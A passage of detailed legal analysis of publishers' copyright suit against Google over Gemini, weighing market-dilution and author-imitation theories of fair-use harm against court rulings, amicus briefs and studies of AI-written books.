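Alsup's ruling is less clear about what would follow if infringing text did reach users. He said only that the authors would then have "a different case". Google could take this to mean that the authors could sue over the outputs, but that the training would still be fair. That reading would fit his practice of judging each use separately, and it would hurt the publishers, who have made no claim over outputs. The publishers could answer that he found the training fair partly because there were no infringing outputs. They have the better argument on the third factor, where he directly tied the amount Anthropic could copy to the amount the public could see.

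The small amount of reproduced text is a problem for the publishers under either ruling. The printed passage is more than four times as long as anything the experts extracted from Llama, but it would fill less than a page of a textbook. The publishers say that Gemini produced the whole section and that they have printed only a few paragraphs of it. They will need to show how many other sections it can produce.

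Alsup would reject the allegations about flooding, because he assumed that AI-generated works would flood the market and held that this made no difference. The allegations about style might do slightly better, because Gemini imitates Becky Lomax on request and Alsup had no such evidence about Claude. But if a traveller chooses the imitation over a Moon guide, Moon loses that customer to the kind of competition Alsup disregarded.

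### Does harm from outputs help Counts I and II?

The publishers' claim that Google infringed by collecting the books, "regardless" of any later training, is close to Alsup's approach. But it makes most of their evidence about outputs irrelevant to Counts I and II. For example, a seaside mystery written by Gemini doesn't show whether Google was entitled to store a publisher's files.

The facts behind Count I are weaker than those about Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had no right to hold those books, while publishers gave Google files to sell through Google Play. The publishers say Google lacked permission to use the files for something else. The price of that permission is a licence fee, and neither judge counted lost licence fees. Alsup condemned Anthropic's library partly because the company kept books it had decided not to train on. Hachette and its co-plaintiffs say they do not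 yet know where Google stored its copies or who had access to them. If Google copied the files only to train Gemini, Alsup might have treated them as training copies, which he found fair.

The conduct alleged in Count II is closer to Anthropic's piracy, but Alsup's ruling leaves Google an argument here too. He distinguished an earlier case, *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, in which Google had copied pirated images only because they were on the websites it was indexing. With Anthropic, he wrote, "piracy was the point". Google can argue that it copied pirated books incidentally while copying much of the web.

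The publishers reply that Google chose what to keep when it made the C4 dataset. Google removed menus, error messages and offensive language, but kept text from a Z-Library site and at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. This weakens Google's argument but doesn't defeat it, because a filter can delete error messages without anyone checking where the remaining text came from.

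Chhabria would reject the word "regardless". He wrote that the *Kadrey* authors were wrong if they meant to treat Meta's downloads as wholly separate from its training, and he found the downloads transformative because the training was. His approach seems to favour Google, but if dilution made the training unfair, Google could no longer use the training to justify collecting the books. Harm from Gemini's outputs would then weigh against Google on all three copyright counts. The publishers can argue both positions because American courts allow plaintiffs to plead conflicting alternatives.

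### Does it matter that users ask for the imitations?

Google may reply that users are responsible for the imitations, since Gemini writes a guide in Lomax's style only when someone asks for one.

The user's role varies widely across the examples. Someone who requests a sequel to *Presumed Innocent* knows whose characters will be in it, but someone who requests the contents of "a principles of economics textbook" may not expect to get Mankiw's. The prompts are also much simpler than those Meta's expert used in *Kadrey* to try to make Llama reproduce text.

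For fair use, what users do is better treated as part of the effect of Google's copying. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit considered how much of a book a determined searcher could piece together from snippets, even though the searcher would have had to do the work. Chhabria's theory likewise depends on people prompting models to write books and then selling those books. The number of users who do this affects the size of the harm, but it makes no difference that they had to type a request.

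Users' choices matter much more in claims that Google is liable for infringement by users. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*.

Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated songs. Cox received more than 163,000 notices of infringement over two years, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports that all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Cox and that Justice Thomas wrote for himself and six others. He wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright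 Infringement*, a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Jones Day explains that a tailored service is one with no substantial lawful use.

The allegations about guardrails would probably fail this test, because the publishers allege only that Google knows Gemini produces substitutes and has not stopped it. Gemini also praises requests and suggests further prompts, which is closer to inducement but still weak evidence of intent. The publishers' phrase "purpose-built" suggests a tailored service, but they also describe Gemini as part of Gmail, Google Docs and Google's search engine, where it plainly has lawful uses.

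Contributory liability also requires that someone else infringe. If a user asks for a new mystery in Turow's style and the result copies only the style, nobody has infringed, so Google is not contributorily liable.

*Cox* does not affect the publishers' three copyright counts, all of which concern copies that Google allegedly made itself. The company in *Cox* carried files its customers had chosen, whereas Gemini composes the text. The publishers could therefore argue that when Gemini reproduces Mankiw's text for someone who never named him, Google is making the copy. *Cox* does not settle that argument, because the Supreme Court was deciding when one party is liable for another's infringement.

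Some secondary claims may also be possible. Justice Sotomayor, joined only by Justice Jackson, argued in a separate opinion for keeping other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Google has already relied on *Cox* against two of the same publishers. Cengage, Elsevier and others sued Google in New York in 2024 over shopping advertisements for pirated textbooks. Hershberger (2026), in *Google Moves to Dismiss Academic Publishers' Suit*, reports that Google asked the court in April to dismiss the rest of that case because of *Cox*.

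### From allegations to evidence

The *Kadrey* authors lost after they had finished gathering evidence on their claims, while the publishers have only just begun. They have a plausible account of harm, which is all they need for now.

Google will probably hire an expert to show that Gemini has had no visible effect on book sales, as Meta did with Llama. The publishers should be better able to respond than the thirteen individual authors who sued Meta, because they hold sales records for thousands of titles and could check whether the kinds of books that Gemini writes well have lost more sales than other kinds.

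The publishers may also struggle to separate Gemini's effect from that of its rivals. A machine-written romance on Amazon could come from ChatGPT or Claude, and Chhabria wanted to know what Llama in particular could do. The publishers' best answer comes from the Supreme Court's test for the fourth factor, under which courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Google's competitors also train on books, so the publishers can argue that a court should consider the combined effect.

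Chhabria may see the publishers' evidence himself in another case. Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, two other publishers and Turow are also suing Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, and a New York court sent that lawsuit to California in September. PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026) reports that they asked for the case to be assigned to Chhabria and said that Meta agreed. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) reports that he ruled on 22 October that the suit was related to *Kadrey*. Evidence about Llama would not show what Gemini can do, but research into how readers choose between human-written and machine-written books could be used in both cases.

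### One class, many markets

The class action is the part of the complaint hardest to reconcile with Chhabria's theory. To recover money for a whole class, the publishers must show that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between members. Chhabria thought dilution depended on the type of book and the fame of its author. He wrote that authors whose works face no real competition from machines may be unable to defeat a fair use defense. The proposed class includes owners of bestselling thrillers, obscure biographies, barbering textbooks and articles on quantum physics, so the same copying might be fair use for some members' works but not for others'.

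Hachette and its co-plaintiffs list five questions that they say the whole class shares, such as whether Google copied the works and whether it did so wilfully. Market harm is not on the list, but one question is whether the copying "constituted infringement", and a judge cannot answer that without deciding fair use.

The publishers could divide the class into groups, with separate evidence for travel guides, romances, textbooks and journals. This would help, but each group would still contain both famous and unknown authors. The publishers could also argue that a judge should assess the effect on a whole market rather than each book's losses, since the fourth fair-use factor covers widespread copying. Statutory damages would make the damages stage easier, because a copyright owner can claim them without proving a lost sale. But they reach that stage only if Google's fair-use defence fails.

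Counts I and II suit a class action much better. If Google took an unauthorised copy of every book, the owners all suffered roughly the same wrong, whatever their sales. The Anthropic settlement likewise paid about the same amount for each pirated book.

Google can also influence whom a ruling binds by choosing when to seek judgment on fair use. Both Anthropic and Meta asked for it before a judge had certified a class. Chhabria explained that a defendant who does this may avoid the expense of fighting over a class, but a victory binds only the named plaintiffs. If Google won that way because Turow is too famous for AI-generated books to replace his, a little-known novelist could still sue.

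## Should competition from non-infringing works count against fair use?

The publishers' argument about a flood of new books depends on whether a book that copies nothing can count against the fair use defense of the company whose copying helped produce it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about this in 2025, and no appeals court has settled it for models that generate text. In 2026 trade bodies, campaigners, a law professor and the US government submitted their views in other AI cases, mostly in amicus briefs, which let outsiders advise the court. Their arguments would apply to Gemini with little change.

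### The words of the statute

The fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying on the "potential market for or value of the copyrighted ...". Supporters of the market dilution theory start by noting that this wording is broad and that Congress did not limit it to the effect of infringing copies. They argue that if readers buy machine-written thrillers instead of a human author's, the market for the author's book has shrunk, even if the machine-written books copy none of its sentences.

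Trade bodies for book, news and scientific publishers make this argument in AAP, N/MA and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in a California lawsuit by authors against the AI company Databricks. They say that the factor covers any "effect" on the market, and that outputs can harm a book's market without being substantially similar to the book. In their view, requiring similarity would confuse the test for infringement with the test for fair use.

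They are right that these are separate tests. The publishers suing Google rely on the copies made for training to show infringement, so they would need to compare a machine-written mystery with a particular book only if the law on market harm required it.

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had read the statute similarly in a May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training. AAP, N/MA and STM quote its warning that the speed and scale of AI output pose "a serious risk of diluting markets for works of the same kind". The Office expected authors to face more competition for sales, and it expected readers to have more trouble finding their books. It also thought outputs resembling an author's work only in style could damage that author's market. It acknowledged that this was uncharted territory, and its reports do not bind judges.

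A literal reading of "effect" is too broad because so many things affect the market for a book, including cruel reviews and parodies that make the original impossible to take seriously. The Supreme Court has already held that some of the resulting losses do not count against fair use.

### What the Supreme Court counts as harm

Both sides rely on *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a 1994 case about a rap parody. The group 2 Live Crew had taken the opening line and bass riff of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and turned the rest into a crude joke about the song. An appeals court presumed that the parody, being commercial, had harmed the market for the song. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and explained that a parody may destroy demand for the original, as a scathing review may for a play, but that this loss is not a harm under copyright law. The relevant harm occurs when people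 take the new work as a substitute for the old one.

Opponents of the dilution theory treat this as close to decisive. In the litigation before Judge Stein, OpenAI argues that its use of books was not substitutive "as a matter of law" and that the court therefore cannot recognise dilution as a harm. The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed by technology trade groups in the Databricks case, likewise says that the theory misconstrues the fair use inquiry.

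But *Campbell* does not go that far. Someone who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one book for another in the ordinary sense. The dispute is whether the substitute must also contain some of the author's expression. 2 Live Crew's song contained some of Orbison's, so the justices had no reason to discuss a rival that borrowed nothing.

In the other Supreme Court cases in the briefs, the rival work also used the owner's expression. In *Harper & Row v. The Nation* (1985), a magazine printed passages from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, and *Time* then cancelled its deal for an excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed to a magazine Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph.

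*Harper & Row* gives the publishers some support. The Court held that once an owner shows a probable link between the infringement and lost revenue, the infringer must prove that the loss "would have occurred had there been no taking of copyrighted expression". That test concerns whether the defendant took expression, and Google allegedly took all of it. But *Time* lost interest because *The Nation* had published Ford's own words. Applying the test to a seaside mystery that copies nobody's words is a stretch.

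*Warhol* probably helps Google, although AAP, N/MA and STM cite it for the point that two works can share a purpose without being perfect substitutes. The Court was comparing two pictures of Prince, both suitable for a magazine story about him, which is very different from comparing a thriller with every thriller Gemini might write.

The precedents require substitution, but none of those cases required a court to decide whether a lawful work can be the substitute. They still tend to weigh against the publishers, because the markets that the Court has protected are ones that copyright reserves to the owner. In *Campbell*, the Court sent the case back for evidence about one such market, the market for non-parody rap versions of Orbison's song.

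### The Justice Department's statement

During its appeal to the Third Circuit, the legal-search company Ross Intelligence pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters, which had sued Ross for copying material from its Westlaw service, replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The document was apparently the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which the Department had filed on 1 September in the OpenAI litigation before Judge Stein in New York.

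Federal law lets the Department file such a statement in any pending lawsuit without asking permission. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this one as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. Sag (2026) notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the judge can ignore it.

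The Department mostly discusses *New York Times* articles, but it says that its legal arguments apply to book authors and publishers too. It rejects dilution outright, for two reasons.

The first is that training a model and producing text with it are separate uses, and a court must judge each on its own. Training does not make anything available to the public, so it cannot replace a book. If a particular output copies too much, the copyright owner can sue over that output. In the Department's view, Chhabria "improperly collapsed" the two uses.

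Separating uses is a respectable method, which the Second Circuit used in *Google Books* and Alsup used for Anthropic's library. But the fourth factor concerns the effect of a use, and effects usually come later. If nothing a model writes can be an effect of training it, training could hardly ever harm a market, and the factor would almost never matter. Even Sag, who agrees with the Department about dilution, does not separate training from outputs so strictly. He argues in his October brief that courts should measure how transformative training is by looking at "outputs under realistic conditions".

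The Department does not keep to the separation itself. It lists the stories, songs and film scripts that people make with language models among the public benefits of training, and asks the court to weigh these in favour of fair use. But when it discusses harm, it says that future outputs are "simply not relevant" to training. A judge could count both the good and bad effects of what models write, or neither, but it is hard to see why only the good effects should count.

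The Department's second argument is that an output with no substantial similarity to a book cannot cause the relevant kind of harm, because it shares only a genre with the book, and nobody owns a genre. The Department relies on *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit gave no real weight to sales lost when readers found a fact in a snippet. This argument is much better than the first because it requires no artificial line between training and writing, and it rests on a precedent that binds Stein.

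Four weeks later, however, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a decision that is awkward for the Department's broader claim. Ross had trained a search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. The tool showed its users no protected text, only passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. The court still held that the copying was not fair, because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The ruling gives the publishers only limited support, since Ross built one product to replace one rival, and its tool generated no works that could flood a market.

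The Department also dismisses the Copyright Office's reasoning as "threadbare" and says that judges owe the Office no deference. It adds that Shira Perlmutter, who was Register of Copyrights when the report appeared, is challenging her removal. The Department is right about deference, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves, but this means they owe the Justice Department no deference either. The government has now given two opposite readings of the same phrase, and a court will have to decide between them on their merits.

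### Copyright and lawful rivals

Copyright has never protected authors from competitors who write their own books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, make the fullest version of this objection in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in the Databricks case. They argue that copyright exists to prevent infringement and encourage new work, so a large supply of new, non-infringing books is a sign that the system is working.

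Their first example is the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik. In 2014 Novik told Congress that she had learned to write by writing fan fiction, which borrows the characters and settings of existing stories. She later published fantasy novels that compete with the kind of books she had learned from. If later competition counted against fair use, they say, it would have counted against Novik's fan fiction.

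The Department of Justice gives a similar example. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and she later named him as her greatest influence. This example is better than Alsup's schoolchildren because Didion made copies. The Department says that, by Chhabria's logic, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published a piece.

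This overstates what follows from Chhabria's theory. Didion's typing could have infringed only the copyright in the stories she typed, and her own essays would not be infringements under any theory of dilution. A court applying his approach would ask whether the typing was fair, and would consider how much it had helped her take readers from Hemingway. Because one more gifted essayist can't have taken many, the typing would almost certainly be fair use, as would Novik's apprenticeship. Neither example shows that the theory gives absurd results for people, because one person can do so little harm by learning to write.

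The examples show that the theory depends on quantity. It doesn't apply to Didion because she, like any human, could write only so much. Opponents find it strange that a lawful activity should become a legal harm when there is enough of it.

EFF and Chamber of Progress answer that point with a hypothetical in which they concede the harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, along with millions of other works. Somebody uses the model to write romances, and Quinn loses money because her fans buy those instead. They say the only question for copyright law is whether the new romances are substantially similar to a *Bridgerton* novel. If they are not, Quinn cannot keep them off the market or demand compensation for the competition.

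That is correct about the romances, but Quinn could accept that they are all lawful and still object that the developer should have paid to copy *Bridgerton*.

EFF and Chamber of Progress answer that the harm must occur in a market that "properly belongs to the copyright-holder", as the Second Circuit put it in a 1998 case. The market for other people's romances does not belong to Quinn. The reply is that nobody says it does, and that the market in question is the one for *Bridgerton* novels, which certainly belongs to Quinn and is shrinking. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about which losses count. The publishers think it is enough that the copyrighted book loses sales, while their opponents also require that the loss come from something copyright forbids. The statute favours the publishers because it mentions only the market for the work, but *Google Books* favours their opponents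 because the lost sales in that case were also sales of the plaintiffs' own books.

Another objection is that dilution holds developers responsible for what their customers do. EFF and Chamber of Progress say that if people use a model as a "novel-generating machine", the law of contributory and vicarious liability should deal with it, and the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*. But in a dilution case the customer's book is lawful, so leaving the harm to that law means no court would ever consider it. That may be the right result, but it needs a justification other than *Cox*.

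### Does scale make it a different kind of harm?

AAP, N/MA and STM argue that old cases about lawful rivals should not decide new ones about AI because of the scale at which AI can produce works. They say that when software can produce books by the thousand, readers are confused about who wrote what and overwhelmed by the choice, and authors lose visibility as well as sales. They cite the Salinger case, in which the trial judge thought that many unauthorised sequels could harm the market for a real one "simply because of reduced novelty or press coverage".

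The passage describes the mechanism well, but it is weak authority for dilution because the judge was discussing sequels that used Holden Caulfield and probably infringed. Salinger had the exclusive right to authorise sequels, but no author has such a right over the publication of thrillers.

EFF and Chamber of Progress respond with the example of photography. Portrait painters feared the camera, which could make thousands of pictures in the time it took to paint one. According to the two groups, photography led to a revival of portrait painting and gave artists a new income from reproductions of their work. This is a useful warning against confident predictions, but it is only one example, and a camera did not need to copy the portraits it competed with.

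They also object to the claim that machines are crowding out people. Most "AI-generated" works, they say, are AI-assisted, because a person had the idea and kept prompting until the result was right. The Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 such works. If so, some of the new books have human authors too, and a rule that protects existing novelists would do so partly by disadvantaging new ones. This argument seems fair for someone who spends weeks shaping a novel with a chatbot's help, but less convincing for a mystery that took 20 minutes and 39 cents to produce.

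Scale affects the benefits of copying as well as the harm. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of the Java programming platform for its Android phones, and said that courts applying the fourth factor may consider the public benefits. The Department of Justice argues that the benefits of language models "far outweigh" any competitive harm.

Chhabria would count as harm only the extra sales lost because of the copying, and that comparison should likewise count only the extra benefits the copying produced. A model trained on licensed and public-domain books could still edit emails and translate letters, so not all of these benefits depend on unlicensed copying. The benefit to count is the difference between the models people have and the models they would have if developers had to pay for licenses.

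That difference could be small or very large, depending on whether licensing works. AAP, N/MA and STM say that AI companies can easily afford it, and note that Databricks was recently valued at $188 billion. Sag replies that licensing may work for millions of rights but will not work for the billions that a leading model needs. He may well be right about the web as a whole, but books are easier to license because there are fewer of them and publishers already handle many of the rights.

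The Justice Department argues that recognising dilution would change the law and that any such change should come from Congress. The publishers argue the same about excusing AI companies from paying. Each side treats its own position as the existing law, so these arguments do not help a judge decide what the existing law is. Congress added a ban on dilution to trademark law in 1995, to protect famous brands from uses that weaken them without confusing anyone. Copyright law has no such provision. This is only modest evidence for the Department's view, because "dilution" is Chhabria's and the Copyright Office's label for an effect on the market, and the copyright statute does cover effects on the market.

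A more ambitious objection is that the Copyright Office's dilution theory is unconstitutional. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), an article in the *Houston Law Review*, reaches this conclusion after distinguishing general competition from the substitution of specific works. The Supreme Court has said that copyright is compatible with free speech partly because it leaves ideas free for everyone, so a rule that let authors control a genre would be very hard to defend. The dilution theory does not go quite that far, because anyone could still write and sell a romance, by hand or with a model whose developer had paid for its training text. A court could also reject the theory without deciding whether it is constitutional, and courts generally prefer to avoid constitutional questions.

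### A collective harm and an individual right

Sag, who supports neither side in the OpenAI litigation, makes a more precise objection to dilution than the complaint that copyright does not forbid competition. He argues that individual rights are "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" known as market dilution. Dilution affects whole genres, while a copyright belongs to a particular owner and covers a particular work.

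A hypothetical example shows the mismatch between copying and harm. Suppose that Google trained Gemini on 100,000 mysteries, each by a different author, and that machine-written mysteries now cost those authors $10 million a year. Gemini would write mysteries just as well without any one of the books, so copying that book caused a loss of about zero. Google could truthfully say this to each author, although together they lose $10 million a year. A mystery writer whose book Google missed loses just as many readers but has no claim.

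Research on image generators supports the first half of this. Zheng Dai and David Gifford reported in August 2026 that these systems' outputs often cannot be attributed to particular training images. Sag cites their study, and EFF and Chamber of Progress cite an account of it from MIT to support the point that the more data a model learns from, the less any single example matters. The study does not show that the same is true of text, and a model can memorise a famous book. For an ordinary mystery among 100,000 others, though, one would expect a similar result.

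The publishers can answer with another passage from *Campbell*, under which judges must consider the effect that conduct like the defendant's would have if it became widespread. On this approach, Google cannot defend itself by arguing about the effect of copying each book separately.

The Department of Justice accepts that the test can be relevant, but says that the competition must still come from the specific use and involve a sufficiently similar substitute. The wording of *Campbell* is also a difficulty, because it refers to the potential market for "the original", a single work. The test was meant to stop a defendant from arguing that one pirated copy of a song does no harm, when a million copies of the same song plainly would. The publishers want to extend it by adding up the copying of a million different books. The extension is reasonable, because otherwise a developer would be safer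 the more books it copied, but no appeals court has approved it.

Even a court that counted such competition against fair use would have trouble with the remedy. If the harm falls on all mystery writers, the natural response is a fund for them, which Congress can set up but judges in copyright cases cannot. In 1992 Congress put a royalty on digital audio recorders and shared the money among the music industry, so that nobody had to prove which songs people had taped. The White House has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing for AI, while suggesting that the legislation should not say when a licence is required. Without such a requirement, a developer confident of its fair-use defence would have little reason to buy a licence.

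Sag's exception is at least as important for the publishers as his objection. He writes that "indirect expressive substitution" may be a harm courts can recognise "in appropriate circumstances". Sag (2024) had already discussed "pervasive or systematic" substitution of this kind in the *Fordham Law Review*, as one consideration in judging whether generative AI is fair use.

Those adjectives suggest a demanding standard. If one reader skips a novel because a chatbot's story satisfied them, the substitution is neither pervasive nor systematic. It might well be both if a company trained a model on a single novelist's books and sold subscribers a similar new novel every month. The word "expressive" presumably matters too, because it distinguishes a reader who wants a brooding courtroom thriller, the kind of thing authors supply through their expression, from one who wants a fact, such as a national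 park's opening hours.

Sag therefore differs from the Justice Department, although he praises its statement. The Department says that outputs without substantial similarity "cannot" cause a harm that counts against fair use, but Sag allows that some of them might.

### Is imitation of one author a stronger case?

Claims about imitation of a named author avoid most of the problems with the general theory. If a reader asks Gemini for a legal thriller in the manner of Scott Turow and reads the result instead of buying one of his books, Turow has clearly lost the sale. Copying his books also plausibly caused the loss, because a model trained without them might write a competent legal thriller but would probably imitate him less convincingly. The finding that outputs are often untraceable matters little here, because the request names the author.

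So Google could no longer say that the harm is collective. The case would also look more like *Ross*, in which one company copied from another and set out to take its customers. It is the best candidate for Sag's exception, since the substitution is indirect but has a definite victim. The Copyright Office made a similar distinction when it mentioned stylistic imitation separately from the larger volume of competing works.

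The legal objection still applies, however, when the harm can be traced to one author. Julia Quinn in the *Bridgerton* example is an identifiable author, as is Hemingway. Quinn's loss is acknowledged, but EFF and Chamber of Progress still say that copyright offers no remedy. Tracing the harm even makes the objection easier to state. When Gemini floods the market for thrillers, the publishers can say that it has profited from the expression in a whole library of them. When it imitates Turow without his characters or plots, his style attracts the reader, and copyright deliberately leaves style free for other writers to use. Stronger evidence that his style caused the loss would therefore also strengthen the objection, because Turow does not own that style.

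Whether imitation is the stronger theory therefore depends on the judge. A judge who agrees with Alsup or the Justice Department would reject both theories, while one who agrees with Chhabria would accept both in principle and find imitation easier to prove. The distinction would matter most to a judge who thought like Sag. Such a judge might dismiss the flood of competing works as a problem for Congress but be open to a claim from an author whose readers were getting an imitation instead.

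The two theories also protect different authors. People rarely ask a chatbot to imitate a novelist they have never heard of, so targeted imitation mainly threatens well-known authors, whom Chhabria expected to be fairly safe from dilution. Turow is therefore a much better plaintiff for the imitation theory than for dilution. But the imitation theory makes the proposed class harder to certify, because each author would need separate evidence of who had asked for imitations, how good they were and how much money the author had lost.

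The publishers have not yet described a non-infringing work that would take sales from an author's books. Their example of a Turow sequel uses his characters, so it belongs under direct substitution, and their example of a Becky Lomax imitation covers a park she has never written about. A stronger example would be a new legal thriller in Turow's style, without his characters, along with evidence that its readers bought fewer of his books.

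## What evidence is there that AI-written books displace human ones?

To prove displacement, the publishers have to show that AI can imitate human writers, that AI-written books are numerous, that readers buy them, and that human authors sell less as a result. Good evidence shows that readers buy AI-written books in large numbers. The evidence that human authors have lost sales is much weaker, and nobody has measured how many of any lost sales resulted from developers copying authors' books.

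### Can AI imitate a named author?

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs write that researchers have "confirmed that readers prefer outputs from AI models trained on copyrighted books" to outputs from models trained on more general text. The plaintiffs appear to mean the experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025).

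The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample excerpts by each author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions.

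The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o model on each author's books.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Judges chose the better-written passage or, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to the author's style.

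The published results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the equivalent percentages and are harder to compare. The largest, 16.65, means that general readers chose the AI passage about 80% of the time. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were about four to one and their odds of choosing the human one were about one to four, a ratio of about 16.

| Readers | Question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned model |
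|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The experiment shows that a model competes better with human imitators after extra training on one author's books, which is not quite what the publishers say the research confirmed. Readers compared AI passages only with human ones, not with passages from other models. The prompted models had also learned from copyrighted books, among much else, so the experiment cannot show how well a model would write without them.

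Ordinary use of Gemini resembles the prompted condition. Someone who asks for a thriller in the manner of Scott Turow usually gives a general model far less help than the 20 excerpts and style description used in the study. Gemini may well have trained on Turow's novels, but it also trained on an enormous amount of other text, so it doesn't specialise in them. Gemini wrote a third of the prompted passages but none of the fine-tuned ones, which produced the most striking results. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models that the researchers could fine-tune through its developer's service.

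Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to emulate that author should not be fair use, but they think general-purpose models have a stronger claim to fair use.

The prompted results still give the publishers some support. General readers, who resemble the book-buying public more than graduates of writing programmes do, slightly preferred the AI prose even though they found it no closer to the author's style. That helps the argument about a flood of competing books more than the argument about imitation. The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. But general readers in the experiment barely agreed with one another about which passages were better, so a small average preference is weak evidence of what any one of them would buy.

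The experiment also did not test whether readers would choose a machine's imitation over new work by the author, which is the choice that matters most to Turow. The human passages came from other people imitating the famous authors, and a reader who prefers a machine's imitation of Atwood to a graduate student's may still want a book by Atwood herself. A good 450-word passage also doesn't prove that a model can hold a reader's interest for 300 pages, although the models in the experiment date from 2024 and newer ones can write much longer texts.

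Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript.

### How many AI-written books are there?

The publishers' main evidence of a flood of AI-written books is Fraiman (2026), *77% of all “Success” Self-Help Books on Amazon are Likely AI*, a study of Amazon's "Success" self-help category. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, published the study and used its own detector.

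The sample was 844 English-language paperbacks published between 31 August and 28 November 2025, all with an average rating of at least four stars. The detector scanned each book's sales description, author biography and sample pages. It flagged the sample pages of 651 books (77%) as likely AI-written, and at least one of the three texts for 90% of the books.

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs add that many of the books appeared "within a narrow time window" and came from hundreds of nominal authors. The window is narrow because the study only looked at books from those three months. The 844 books had 773 authors, and all but 29 published only one book in the sample. Some were very productive, including one with 397 books to his name. Fraiman also found that real people using AI are more common in this category than invented authors.

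The detector's reliability is hard to judge because the study reports no error rate and includes no comparison group of books from before chatbots. The Week's *When bots write books* describes a science fiction writer, Antonio Bricio, whose manuscript Originality.ai rated as AI-written with 100% certainty. After he deleted a few sentences, the tool rated it 100% human. This is one anecdote, but it is a good reason not to accuse an individual author based on the detector's result alone.

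An overall share is less sensitive to such mistakes. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-written book in ten and caught every AI-written one, the true share would still be about 74%. The sample is a bigger problem, because the study required a four-star average and so left out unrated books as well as those that readers disliked. It therefore doesn't support the headline's claim about "all" books in the category, and the figure isn't evidence about thrillers or textbooks.

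The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) provide much better evidence in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon in 30 categories and found that the total rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a rival detector. It found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% in 2025.

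Those figures depend on the detector. Holloway makes this point about a widely shared graph of AI-generated books in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output*. But Reimers and Waldfogel have two good checks on their figures. First, Pangram flagged a low share of books from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. Second, the growth in releases gives nearly the same answer without a detector. If AI accounts for the whole rise from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month, it was used in about two-thirds of new books in late 2025.

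Pangram can also miss AI text. In the experiment with famous authors, it caught 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. If people are selling novels written by models fine-tuned on a favourite author, these studies probably count most of them as human, including the closest imitations.

Travel grew fastest of all the categories. Its busiest month in 2025 had about nine times as many new titles as its busiest month in 2022, and the share with AI text was high. Self-help grew about fivefold. The travel figures support the publishers' choice of travel guides as an example far better than the "Success" study does.

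### Do readers buy them?

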